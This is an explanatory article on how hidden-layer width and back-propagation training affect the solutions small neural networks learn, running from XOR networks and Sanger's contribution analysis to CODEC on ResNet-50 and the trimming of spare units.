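# How the number of hidden units and back-propagation training shape the solutions neural networks learn

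## Hidden units, back-propagation and the ways two solutions can differ

An artificial neural network is a system of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. Its designer chooses the architecture, which consists of the number of units, their arrangement in layers and the connections between them. Training then adjusts the weights on examples until the network performs its task. Many settings of the weights may do this equally well, and each is a solution. Two solutions can agree on every training example and still work differently inside. Which one a network learns may depend on the number of units, the training procedure or the initial weights. Dennis Sanger studied this question in 1989 using a small reading network, and researchers have since studied it in image classifiers and language models.

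### What a hidden unit computes

In the simplest network of interest, a layer of hidden units lies between the inputs and the output. Hidden unit j multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a function g to the sum. The output unit does the same with the activities of the hidden units:

h_j = g(w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + b_j)

y = g(v_1·h_1 + v_2·h_2 + … + v_n·h_n + c)

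The number n is the width of the layer. In a threshold unit, g gives 1 if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), is a smoothed version of that step. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the classic demonstration that hidden units matter. The output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No single threshold unit can compute this. The unit must stay off for (0, 0), so its threshold is at least zero. It must turn on for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each weight exceeds the threshold. The sum of the weights then exceeds the threshold too, so the unit wrongly turns on for (1, 1).

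### What back-propagation does

In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a way to train networks with hidden units. Such networks are difficult to train because the examples specify what the output should be but not what any hidden unit should do. The error is half the squared difference between the output y and the target t, summed over the examples. Back-propagation uses calculus to compute how fast the error would change if each weight changed (the gradient), then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

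Each training step has two passes. The forward pass computes the activities from input to output. The backward pass starts from an error signal at the output, (t − y)·y·(1 − y) for a logistic unit, and sends it back through the same connections. Hidden unit j receives that signal multiplied by its outgoing weight v_j and by h_j·(1 − h_j). Each weight then changes by the product of the activity at its sending end, the error signal at its receiving end and a small constant, the learning rate. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, describes training as moving downhill on a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the error.

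The starting weights matter a good deal. If all hidden units start with equal weights, they receive equal error signals, change by equal amounts and stay equal, so a layer of fifty units would be no more useful than a layer of one. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore started from small random weights. During training, these small differences grow until the units do different jobs, which nothing in the procedure assigns beforehand. A number called the seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

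### Minimal networks and spare units

A minimal network is the smallest network of a given kind that can perform the task, and any additional hidden units are spare. The minimum depends on how the network is connected. XOR needs two hidden units if every connection must pass through the hidden layer, but only one if the inputs also connect directly to the output. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved that training this one-unit network reaches the correct solution with probability one.

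Even that single hidden unit can serve different functions. Rumelhart and colleagues drew by hand a one-unit solution in which the hidden unit turns on when both inputs are on and then suppresses the output. When they trained the same architecture, the hidden unit in one run turned on when neither input was on.

### Exclusive-or by hand

A network with two hidden units and no direct connections can still do the task in more than one way. The table gives weights for two such solutions and for a third that uses four hidden units. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 in all three.

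| Solution | Hidden unit | Weight from x_1 | Weight from x_2 | Threshold | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR and AND | at least one on (OR) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| | both on (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| One-sided | first only | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| | second only | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lookup table | neither | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| | first only | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| | second only | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
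| | both | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |

The OR-and-AND solution in effect counts the active inputs and excludes a count of two. In the one-sided solution, each hidden unit instead responds when one input is active and the other is not. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine the strategy, even in a minimal network, and the lookup table's two extra units allow more strategies.

Which hidden units the lookup table needs depends on the output threshold, even when the hidden layer stays the same. With the threshold at 0.5, removing the "neither" and "both" units leaves the one-sided solution, which still gets all four answers right. With the threshold lowered to −0.5, the full network still answers correctly, but those two units are now essential and the one-sided pair can be removed instead.

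A threshold unit with two inputs can compute 14 of the 16 possible logical functions, so a network with two hidden units and one output unit can combine them in 14³ = 2,744 ways. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, worked through these combinations and found that exactly 16 compute XOR. They form two families of eight. In one family the hidden units compute OR and AND; in the other they compute "first input only" and "second input only". Within each family, the solutions differ only in the order of the hidden units and in which of them are negated.

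Bland also calculated how much of the space of possible weights each combination fills, if every weight is equally likely to take any value between fixed limits. All 16 together fill about 0.08 per cent of the space. Adding up the figures for each family shows that the one-sided family fills exactly twice as much as the OR-and-AND family, so drawing weights at random until a network computes XOR would produce a one-sided solution two times in three.

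Informal notes on XOR networks by a fellow of SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describe 100 training runs with two hidden logistic units. The fully successful runs formed a single cluster. In each, the hidden units computed the negations of AND and OR, which puts these runs in the family with the smaller share. Most runs failed on one of the four patterns, and the author suspected a poor choice of starting weights, so this is thin evidence about back-propagation in general. It does show that a family's size need not predict which solutions a particular training set-up will find. For linear and very wide networks, researchers can infer more from theory about which solution training selects.

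### Differences that change nothing

Some differences between solutions are trivial because they don't change what the network computes. In a network with n hidden tanh units and a plain weighted sum as its output, swapping two hidden units along with all their weights doesn't change the sum, and n units can be ordered in n! ways. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight also leaves the sum unchanged. Each unit can be flipped or not, which gives 2^n combinations. Every solution therefore has n! × 2^n equivalent versions, which is 8 for two units, 384 for four and about 3.7 billion for ten. With logistic or threshold units, the flip turns a unit into its negation and shifts the output bias to compensate, which is why each of the two XOR families has eight members.

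Sussmann showed in 1992 that two tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only by reordering hidden units and flipping signs, provided neither has a redundant unit. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives a new proof and spells out the condition: every hidden unit has at least one non-zero incoming weight and at least one non-zero outgoing weight, and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. If two such networks agree over any region of inputs, however small, they have the same number of hidden units and differ only in these two ways.

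Agreement on four patterns is a much weaker condition. The threshold of the OR unit above could be anywhere from 0 to just below 1 without changing any of the four answers. *Approximation of Boolean Functions by Sigmoidal Networks* (Blum, 1989) proved that networks of smooth units also have a continuous family of exact XOR solutions. Moving along such a family changes the function at inputs that the task leaves unspecified.

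### What one spare unit adds

A spare unit makes a different sort of freedom possible, in which the weights vary continuously and the output stays the same for every input whatever. Suppose a hidden unit has activity h and outgoing weight a. Replace it with two copies that have the same incoming weights and bias, and give one copy the outgoing weight αa and the other (1 − α)a. Their joint contribution is

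αa·h + (1 − α)a·h = a·h

for any value of α. A minimal network has no room for the second copy. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists two further ways to add a unit without changing the function: give it an outgoing weight of zero, or give it incoming weights of zero, so that its activity is constant and the output bias can absorb it.

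Extra hidden units can connect solutions that were previously separate. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) consider a minimal network whose solutions differ only in the order of the hidden units, so each solution is an isolated point. Adding one unit to each hidden layer connects them all. In a network with a single hidden layer, the path begins with a spare unit whose outgoing weight is zero. Its incoming weights are gradually changed to match those of a working unit, and the working unit's outgoing weight is then gradually transferred to the copy, which leaves the original unit spare. Repeating these steps can put the units in any order without ever changing the network's output. Farrugia-Roberts proved the corresponding result for tanh networks, where solutions can also differ by sign flips.

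The SERI MATS notes suggest that training does land near settings with an exactly redundant unit, even though these are a vanishing fraction of all possible settings. In 20 runs with three hidden units, about 70 per cent of the networks contained a unit that the author could delete without changing any of the four classifications. In at least one of the others, two hidden units computed the same logical function and each supplied half of the weight to the output. Deleting one of them broke the network, but doubling the other's outgoing weight repaired it.

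Designers mostly add spare units because training tends to go better with them. Rumelhart and colleagues report that a network with two hidden units learned XOR in about 245 presentations of the patterns, and one with 32 learned it in about 120. Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019), in *Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures*, sampled the error landscape for XOR and found that training could get stuck at three levels of error with two hidden units, two levels with four units, and none with 20. Bland disputes that such traps exist for two logistic units, and argues that flat stretches of the landscape merely look like them. The two studies used different hidden functions and different measures of error, so they may both be right. Hinton had already observed that poor stopping points are rare when a network has a few more units than it needs, and one reason he gave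 was the "very large number of qualitatively different perfect solutions". If Hinton is right, having so many solutions makes a wide network easy to train, but also makes it hard to predict which one it will learn.

### Four levels of difference

Two solutions can differ in their unit roles, their representation, their strategy and their behaviour on new inputs. A difference at one of these four levels need not bring a difference at the next, so each of the nine cases that follow is discussed in terms of these levels.

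A unit's role is what a single hidden unit responds to and which outputs it affects. Roles are the easiest thing to change. Reordering can give unit 1 the role of unit 2, so comparing two trained networks unit by unit is meaningful only after matching their units. After a split, removing one of the resulting units can remove anything from none of the original unit's contribution, at α = 0, to all of it, at α = 1.

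A representation is the pattern of activity across the hidden layer for each input, together with the distances between those patterns. For XOR the patterns are these:

| Input | Correct output | OR and AND | One-sided | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |

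The OR-and-AND solution gives both mixed inputs the same pattern, so the information about which input was on is lost. The one-sided solution keeps that information but gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same pattern. In the lookup table, all four patterns are equally far apart. Reordering units and flipping signs preserve every distance, but splitting a unit does not. Adding a second copy of the OR unit increases the distance between the patterns for (0, 0) and (1, 0) from 1 to √2, while the distance between those for (1, 0) and (1, 1) stays at 1. Two networks can therefore have different representations by this measure even though they compute the same function in the same way.

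The strategy is the procedure that leads from input to output, such as counting the active inputs or checking each side separately. Telling two strategies apart takes some judgement. A similar issue arises with local representations, which use one unit for each concept, and distributed ones, in which many units share each concept. Hinton points out that whether a representation counts as local or distributed depends on the terms a person uses to describe the network. The OR-and-AND solution is local if they describe it in terms of "at least one" and "both", but distributed if they describe it in terms of the four input patterns.

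Behaviour on new inputs is the only level that can be checked without looking inside the network. When both inputs are 0.5, the OR-and-AND solution outputs 1, because the sum of the inputs lies between its two thresholds, and the one-sided solution outputs 0. The lookup table outputs 0 if its output threshold is 0.5 and 1 if it is −0.5, although its hidden units are inactive in both cases. By Sussmann's theorem, if two tanh networks without redundant units agree at every point of some region, they are the same network up to the order and sign of their hidden units, so they also match at the other three levels. If a network has a redundant unit, even agreement on all inputs does not determine its unit roles or its representation.

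## Sanger's reading network and its contribution analysis

The hidden units in the XOR solutions above have names such as "both" and "first only" because a person chose their weights, but hidden units that get their weights from training don't come with names. In *Contribution Analysis* (1989), published in the journal *Connection Science*, Dennis Sanger proposed a way to work out after training which hidden units are responsible for which outputs. He tried it on a small version of NETtalk, a network that learns to turn written English into speech.

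### The NETtalk task

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave NETtalk a window of seven characters and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. Each position has its own group of 29 input units, 203 in all, and one unit in each group turns on to indicate the character there. The input units feed a layer of hidden units, which feed output units that together encode a phoneme, one of the distinct sounds of the language. When the window is centred on the "c" in "cat", the target is /k/. The other positions matter because "c" is pronounced /s/ in "cell".

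English spelling mixes regular patterns with exceptions, so nobody can specify in advance how the hidden units should divide the work. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) had already analyzed the full network. Sanger wanted a general method for assigning responsibilities to individual hidden units and groups of them.

### Why weights and activations mislead

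Researchers at the time usually examined either a network's weights or the activations of its hidden units. Shultz and Elman (1993), in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain Sanger's objection to using either alone. A large weight has little effect if the unit sending activity through it is nearly silent, and a very active unit has little effect if its outgoing weight is small. Sanger therefore multiplied the two. For input pattern i, hidden unit j and output unit k, the contribution is

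c_ijk = a_ij · w_jk · (2t_ik − 1)

where a is the hidden unit's activation, w is its weight to the output unit and t is the target, either 0 or 1. The last factor is +1 when the target is 1 and −1 when it is 0. A positive contribution therefore always pushes the output towards the correct answer.

The following invented numbers describe four hidden units that feed one logistic output unit with no bias.

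| Hidden unit | Activation | Weight to output | Contribution if target is 1 | Contribution if target is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| C | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.40 | −1.40 |
| D | 0.50 | −1.0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Unit C affects the output most, although unit A has by far the largest weight and unit B the largest activation. The weighted sum is 1.39, which gives an output of 0.80. Deleting A lowers the output only to 0.75 and deleting B only to 0.77, while deleting C lowers it to 0.50, midway between the two answers. Because the output unit adds its inputs, deleting a hidden unit subtracts that unit's contribution, its activation times its weight, from the sum. Contributions can therefore help estimate how well a network will withstand damage and decide which units to trim.

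Contributions can also distinguish between strategies for solving the same problem. In the OR-and-AND solution to XOR, the OR unit contributes −1 when both inputs are on, which moves the output away from the correct answer, and the AND unit cancels this with +1. In the one-sided solution, no unit ever makes a negative contribution.

However, contributions don't show whether a network needs a unit. When both inputs are off, the lookup table's "neither" unit contributes +1 at both output thresholds considered earlier, but the network needs that unit at only one of them.

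### Slicing the array

Sanger calculated a contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input pattern. A network with 5 output units, 10 hidden units and 100 patterns would give a three-dimensional array of 5,000 numbers. He then took two-dimensional slices through the array. The slice for one output unit is a table of 10 hidden units by 100 patterns, which shows how the contributions to that output are distributed across the hidden units. The slice for one hidden unit is a table of 5 output units by 100 patterns, which shows what that unit contributes to each output.

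Sanger summarised each slice with principal components analysis (PCA), a statistical method for finding the main ways in which measurements vary together. In a slice for one output unit, each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. PCA finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. These directions are the components. Suppose three hidden units contribute strongly for one group of words and little for the rest. Their contributions rise and fall together, so a single component can describe all three. Each unit has a loading, which measures how closely it follows the component, and each pattern has a score, which gives its position along the component.

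A slice for one output unit can therefore identify groups of hidden units that contribute to the same function, which Sanger treated as distributed responsibility. A slice for one hidden unit identifies that unit's local responsibilities. The same network can have both kinds of responsibility, so the analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the network's representation is local or distributed.

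### More hidden units, smaller shares

Sanger appears to have concluded from the small reading network that a hidden unit's responsibility is inversely proportional to the total number of hidden units, and that the network uses identical patterns of hidden units for redundant output units, which duplicate each other's information.

Part of the inverse relation is arithmetic. A logistic output unit needs a weighted sum of about 2.2 to reach 0.9, regardless of the number of hidden units. With no bias, the average contribution must then be 0.44 with five hidden units and 0.11 with twenty. That average is the same whether all twenty units contribute 0.11 each or two contribute 1.1 each and the rest contribute nothing. The relation is informative about training only if it holds for individual units, which would mean that the network distributes the sum across its hidden units, including the spare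 ones.

The training rule gives some reason to expect this. While the output is too low, back-propagation increases the outgoing weight of every active hidden unit at once, in proportion to its activation, and the increases stop when the error disappears. When more units are active, each weight has grown less by then. But this argument holds only if the hidden units start with similar activations, and it doesn't rule out a few units coming to contribute more than the others as their incoming weights change.

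Even if the work does spread evenly, a smaller share changes each unit's role but not necessarily the network's strategy. For example, splitting each hidden unit of a five-unit network into four equal copies cuts every contribution to a quarter, as inverse proportion requires, but leaves the function and the strategy unchanged. The distances between the hidden patterns all double, so the representation also keeps its shape. A trained network with twenty hidden units might well use a different strategy from one with five, but we can't tell that from the size of each unit's share.

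The claim about redundant outputs is easier to derive from the training rule. Suppose two output units have the same target on every pattern, and each output is a plain weighted sum of the hidden activities. Let d be the difference between their two lists of incoming weights. If the biases are equal, one pass of training through all the patterns changes this difference by

Δd = −η · Σ_i (d · h_i) h_i

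where h_i is the list of hidden activities for pattern i and η is the learning rate. With a small learning rate, this shrinks any part of d that makes the two outputs differ on the training patterns. If the hidden activities vary in enough directions, the two sets of weights converge, and so do the contributions. Logistic output units complicate the algebra, although both still have the same targets and receive the same hidden activities. A designer who duplicates an output can therefore predict something about the trained network, namely that the duplicates will rely on the same hidden units, without being able to predict what those hidden units do.

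### Three networks for each task

Sanger's method describes one trained network at a time, so Shultz and Elman asked whether different networks trained on the same task would give similar results. They used cascade-correlation, which Fahlman and Lebiere (1990) developed in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* as an alternative to training a network of fixed size. The procedure starts without hidden units and adds them one at a time, freezing each unit's incoming weights after adding it. Each new unit receives connections from the inputs and the earlier hidden units, and the inputs also connect directly to the outputs.

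In this procedure, training determines the number of hidden units, so Shultz and Elman didn't vary it themselves. The procedure also never sends error signals back through the hidden units. The experiment therefore provides limited evidence about width and back-propagation, but it is still a useful check on how much independently trained networks have in common.

Because the inputs connect directly to the outputs, Shultz and Elman counted contributions from input units as well as hidden units. They put all the contributions in one table, with a column for each connection to an output unit and a row for each pattern, so they did not need to take slices. Then they applied PCA to the correlations between columns. They kept only components that accounted for at least as much variation as a single column, rotated them to make them easier to interpret, and discarded those that added little.

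In one task, Shultz and Elman trained three networks on a continuous version of XOR. The inputs were 100 points in a square divided into four quadrants, and the target was positive when exactly one of the two coordinates was above 0.5. The networks recruited different numbers of hidden units, and their components differed in loadings and interpretation. Yet two components were enough in all three networks, and the component scores formed four clusters of 25 points, one for each quadrant. The hidden units separated the clusters jointly, with no unit dedicated to a single quadrant.

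Some of this agreement is built into the analysis. Suppose both direct weights from the inputs to the output are positive. After multiplication by the sign of the target, the two inputs' contributions are small and negative in the low-low quadrant, and large and negative in the high-high quadrant. In the mixed quadrants they are positive, with one small and the other large. These two columns therefore separate the four quadrants without any contribution from the hidden units. The clusters are real, but three networks whose hidden units use quite different strategies could all produce them.

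The arithmetic tasks reveal more about what the hidden units do. In the addition task, a network received two whole numbers from 0 to 9 and had to classify their sum as greater than, less than or equal to a third number. All three networks had two components. One ran from "greater" to "less" with "equal" in the middle, and the other separated "equal" from the other two answers. The hidden unit mainly detected equality. It did not need to do the addition, since any unit adds its weighted inputs.

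Multiplication requires more from the hidden units because no weighted sum of two numbers equals their product. The three networks trained on it had three or four components, and contributions from some hidden units were now associated with the component that separated "greater" from "less". Other components grouped the problems by the particular values being multiplied.

Shultz and Elman also trained three networks to both add and multiply, with an extra input that indicated which operation to perform. Each network had three components and separated addition from multiplication problems, even though no output unit had to indicate the operation. In one network, the components accounted for 30.2, 21.9 and 20.2 per cent of the variation, leaving more than a quarter unaccounted for.

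Shultz and Elman conclude that the networks draw the distinctions "afforded by the training set", despite considerable variation in the details. This coarse similarity in representations gives some support to generalising from one network to others trained on the same data, but only about which problems the networks keep apart. The results count against generalising about how many hidden units a network uses or what each unit does. Three networks per task is also a small sample, and the components do not rule out differences in strategy.

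### Why the target and the scaling had to go

Shultz and Elman's hardest task exposed a problem with multiplying contributions by the sign of the target. The networks had to distinguish two interlocking spirals, each with 97 points and three turns around the centre. For every point (x, y) on one spiral, the point (−x, −y) lies on the other. In all three networks, the points with the highest and lowest scores on the main components formed an hourglass-shaped region, though its orientation varied between networks. Whenever this region included a point on one spiral, it also included the opposite point on the other, so the networks seemed to represent the two points in much the same way even though their correct answers were opposite.

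The formula explains at least part of this symmetry. Let w be the weight from the first input to the output. If a point on the spiral with negative targets has first coordinate x, its contribution is w · x · (−1). The opposite point has first coordinate −x and a positive target, so its contribution is w · (−x) · (+1), which is the same. The direct input contributions therefore match for every such pair, whatever weights the network has learned. Without the sign factor, they would have opposite signs, which would distinguish the two points.

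Shultz and Elman recognised that the scaling hid information the network used to separate the spirals. They also pointed out that a network has no access to the target while it processes an input, because the target is used only to correct the error during training. Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, left out the target's sign and defined a contribution as activation times weight alone. Without the sign, the analyst can no longer tell whether a contribution helps or hinders the correct answer.

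A second change concerned the PCA itself. Correlations ignore scale, and a hidden unit's outgoing weight multiplies its activation by the same constant on every pattern. Doubling the weight doubles all the unit's contributions but leaves their correlations with other units' contributions unchanged. In an analysis of correlations, a unit with a weight of 0.2 therefore counts as much as an otherwise identical unit with a weight of 6. When contributions are unscaled, only the weight's sign affects the correlations, so the analysis differs little from one of activations alone, which defeats Sanger's original purpose.

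In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1994) therefore recommended the variance-covariance matrix, which keeps the differences in scale. They report that it gives more valid insights because it takes the weights into account.

The number of hidden units affects the results of both kinds of PCA. For example, someone could take a component that describes a single hidden unit and split that unit into two identical copies, each with half the outgoing weight. The variance along that component would double in PCA on correlations, because each copy counts as a full unit. It would halve in PCA on covariances, because each copy has a quarter of the original variance and the two add up to half. Components can therefore differ between a narrow network and a wide one even when both perform the same computation.

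### Contributions inside a deep network

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same idea to modern image classifiers, using a method called CODEC, short for contribution decomposition. The paper doesn't cite Sanger and approaches the subject from neuroscience, where a cell's receptive field describes what makes it respond and its projective field describes its effect on the cells that follow. Its case for combining the two closely resembles Sanger's case for multiplying activation by weight.

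Sanger's formula applies only to units that connect directly to the output. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with many layers, most hidden units affect the output only through later layers. One substitute for the missing weight is the gradient, the rate at which the output y changes as hidden unit j's activity changes, which gives a contribution of

h_j · ∂y/∂h_j

When a hidden unit feeds directly into a plain weighted sum, the gradient is the outgoing weight, so activation times gradient is just activation times weight. In other cases, this measure can fail badly. Suppose the output equals the hidden unit's activity up to a ceiling of 1, and the activity is 3. A small change in activity doesn't change the output, so the gradient and the contribution are both zero, even though the unit produces the whole output.

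Melander and colleagues mainly used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient as activity rises from a baseline to its actual value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from zero to 3 and zero for the rest, so the average is one third. Multiplying this by the activity of 3 gives a contribution of 1, which is the amount the output rises. In general, the contributions add up to the output minus any output already present at the baseline. The researchers approximated the average in ten steps.

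ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes, so calculating contributions to every class would have produced an enormous version of Sanger's three-dimensional array. Melander and colleagues instead calculated contributions only to the score of the class the network rated highest for each image. This also deals with the problem of the sign, because a positive contribution pushes towards the network's own answer, whether right or wrong. The method therefore needs no labels.

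Melander and colleagues carried out the calculation for 50,000 images. Hidden units in this kind of network form channels, groups that look for the same feature at different places in the image, and they added up the contributions within each channel. They then replaced Sanger's PCA with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct its input from a small number of active components, which they call modes. The autoencoder typically had three times as many modes as the layer had channels. PCA can't find more components than the table has columns, and it doesn't encourage each pattern of contributions to use only a few.

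Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were at every layer they examined, so many channels are active but do little to determine the answer. Contributions became more concentrated in later layers. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones elsewhere in the image, but this relationship weakened with depth.

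The main result was that the researchers could control the network's behaviour by removing selected channels. For each class, they identified the mode that best matched it and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. They could abolish recognition of a class by removing fewer channels when they used contribution modes instead of modes based on activations. For the class "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels picked out by the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and largely spared the others. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise little besides that class. In a vision transformer, an image classifier with a different architecture, contributions again gave better targets than activations, but removing channels was less effective overall.

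In these interventions, the researchers changed the network and measured what happened, which makes CODEC's evidence stronger than a correlation between components and categories. The results support claims about which channels the classifier relies on, but the number of separate computations it performs is harder to determine, partly because the number of modes depends on the autoencoder. A larger autoencoder produced more modes that matched classes, but the additional ones seemed mostly redundant. Melander and colleagues obtained nearly identical results with different autoencoder seeds, but they used the same ResNet-50 each time, so these results don't show whether another classifier trained on the same images would have similar modes.

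## Rule-learning networks trained with spare units and then trimmed

In the late 1980s, researchers removed hidden units from trained networks. Melander and colleagues later did much the same with channels in ResNet-50, but the earlier researchers usually wanted to keep the smaller network, which they hoped would do better on new inputs and be readable as a few simple rules. In *Skeletonization*, a 1988 conference paper, Mozer and Smolensky proposed training a network with spare units and then trimming the units that mattered least.

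### How much a unit matters

Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of unit i as the error without the unit minus the error with it:

ρ_i = E(without i) − E(with i)

Calculating this exactly means running every training pattern through the network again for each unit. To save time, Mozer and Smolensky imagined multiplying the unit's activity by a coefficient α_i, which is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is absent. If the error changed along a straight line between those two values, the relevance would be

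ρ_i ≈ −∂E/∂α_i, evaluated at α_i = 1

Back-propagation gives this derivative for every unit in a single backward pass.

The estimate is related to Sanger's contributions. Suppose a hidden unit feeds one logistic output y, and the error is the absolute difference between y and the target. For a single pattern, the estimate is the unit's contribution multiplied by y(1 − y), the slope of the logistic function at that output. In the earlier example with four hidden units, deleting unit C lowers the output by 0.30, but the estimate is 0.22. For unit A, both numbers are about 0.05. The straight-line assumption therefore works well for minor units but understates the importance of major ones. In this example, it still ranks all four units correctly.

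Inputs can differ much more in relevance, the rise in error when an input is removed, than in the size of their weights. In one of Mozer and Smolensky's tasks, input A alone determined the output, but inputs B and C were partly correlated with it. Over 100 training runs, the average weights from A, B and C were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, in the same order as the correlations. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing C raised it by only 0.06.

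Another task combined a rule with an exception. The output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs, A to D, were off. In networks with two hidden units, one unit came to respond to the rule and the other to the exception. Over 100 runs, estimated relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

These figures depend on measuring the error as an absolute difference. With the squared error used in training, the estimates were 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, which ranks them in the wrong order. Squaring the error multiplies each pattern's share of the estimate by the error that remains on it, so patterns the network has learned well contribute little to it. Because the network always learned the exception last, that pattern dominated the result.

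Trimming the exception unit would leave a network that follows a single rule and gets 15 of the 16 patterns right. This is what Mozer and Smolensky meant by understanding a network in terms of minimal rules. They thought a person might reasonably prefer a simple network that is right 95 per cent of the time to a complex one that is always right.

### Why start with spare units

Networks with few hidden units tend to generalise better, meaning that they do better on inputs outside the training set, but they learn slowly. Mozer and Smolensky therefore argued for starting with many units and trimming them, rather than training a small network from the start, because this might combine fast learning with good generalisation. They trained the network until its outputs were close enough to the targets, removed the least relevant unit, retrained, and repeated these steps until the network reached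 a size chosen in advance.

One test of trimming used a multiplexor, a task in which two inputs select which of four others the output should copy. Of the networks trained with four hidden units from the start, 17 per cent failed to learn within 1,000 passes through the training patterns. Networks that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed. The networks that started with eight typically learned in 25 passes and needed 45 in total to reach four units, compared with 52 for networks that had four throughout.

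In a harder test, the networks had to memorise random outputs for 20 random inputs. Mozer and Smolensky generated ten such sets and ran each 100 times. Standard networks, which started with two hidden units, failed in 17 per cent of runs, while networks trimmed from six units to two failed in 8.3 per cent. The trimmed networks did better on nine of the ten sets, but on the other they failed in 55 per cent of runs, compared with 38 per cent for the standard networks.

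These results support starting with spare hidden units as a way to find a small solution. They do not show how well the networks generalise, because neither experiment tested them on new inputs. The random task also had no underlying rule, so trimming a network to a few units is not in itself evidence that it has found a rule.

### What plain back-propagation does with spare units

Mozer and Smolensky were surprised by how easily their networks recovered from trimming. The networks often performed well enough after losing a hidden unit, even before retraining, so the researchers concluded that the networks were not distributing the solution across all their hidden units.

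In the 1989 conference paper *Dynamic Behavior of Constrained Back-Propagation Networks*, Chauvin came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The networks classified short speech recordings into nine phonemes. Chauvin counted a hidden unit as dead if its contribution to any output was at least 50 times smaller than the total from all hidden units, over all the input patterns. By this test, networks trained with standard back-propagation usually used most or all of their hidden units, even when they were larger than necessary. The exact representation depended on the initial weights.

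The two findings are compatible, because a unit can contribute without being necessary. In the earlier example of 20 hidden units that contribute 0.11 each, none is dead by Chauvin's test, but removing any one of them lowers the output only from 0.90 to 0.89. The test also depends on the number of hidden units. If more than 50 units contributed equally, every one of them would count as dead, although together they would produce the output. Chauvin's networks had at most 11 units, so they didn't have this problem.

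In the doctoral thesis *Learning and Generalization in Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Smieja (1989) also argued that networks spread information across all their weights, citing as evidence that weights became smaller as the hidden layer grew. From 10 to 70 hidden units, the standard deviation of the incoming weights fell from 2.24 to 1.06, and that of the outgoing weights from 0.74 to 0.31.

These figures don't establish that the work is spread across the units. If the original ten units kept their weights and the other 60 had weights of zero, the standard deviations would fall to about 0.85 and 0.28. Smieja's figures are not far above these, and spare units that kept some of their random starting weights could account for the difference. We would need the weights or contributions of individual units to tell the two possibilities apart.

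Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, examined individual hidden units. They generated training data with a "teacher" network that had five hidden units and random weights, then trained "student" networks with 5, 15 or 25 hidden units to reproduce its output. For each teacher unit, they found the student unit with the most similar weights. The larger students often contained closer matches, and their extra weights contributed little.

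A closer match is partly due to chance when there are 25 units to choose from instead of five. Lawrence and colleagues also judged the contribution of the extra weights from diagrams of only a few networks. Still, their result is evidence against the idea that back-propagation always spreads the computation across all available units. In these studies, the number of hidden units alone was not enough to predict how many would matter.

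### Penalties and distributed bottlenecks

Changing the training procedure can also leave fewer units active. Chauvin added two penalties to the error, one for hidden activity and one for the size of the weights. Networks that started with 4 to 11 hidden units ended every run with two or three active, and the task required at least two. So with the same architecture and speech data, hidden units took on quite different roles depending on what the training procedure minimised.

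Hanson and Pratt, in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, another 1988 conference paper, applied a penalty to each hidden unit as a whole. If W_i is the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, one version of the penalty is

B_i = W_i / (1 + λW_i)

where λ is a constant. The slope of this penalty is 1/(1 + λW_i)², so it becomes less steep as the weights grow. With λ = 1, a unit whose weights sum to 0.1 experiences 100 times as much pressure to shrink as one whose weights sum to 10. Weak units therefore tend to disappear while strong ones survive. A second version used an exponential function to similar effect.

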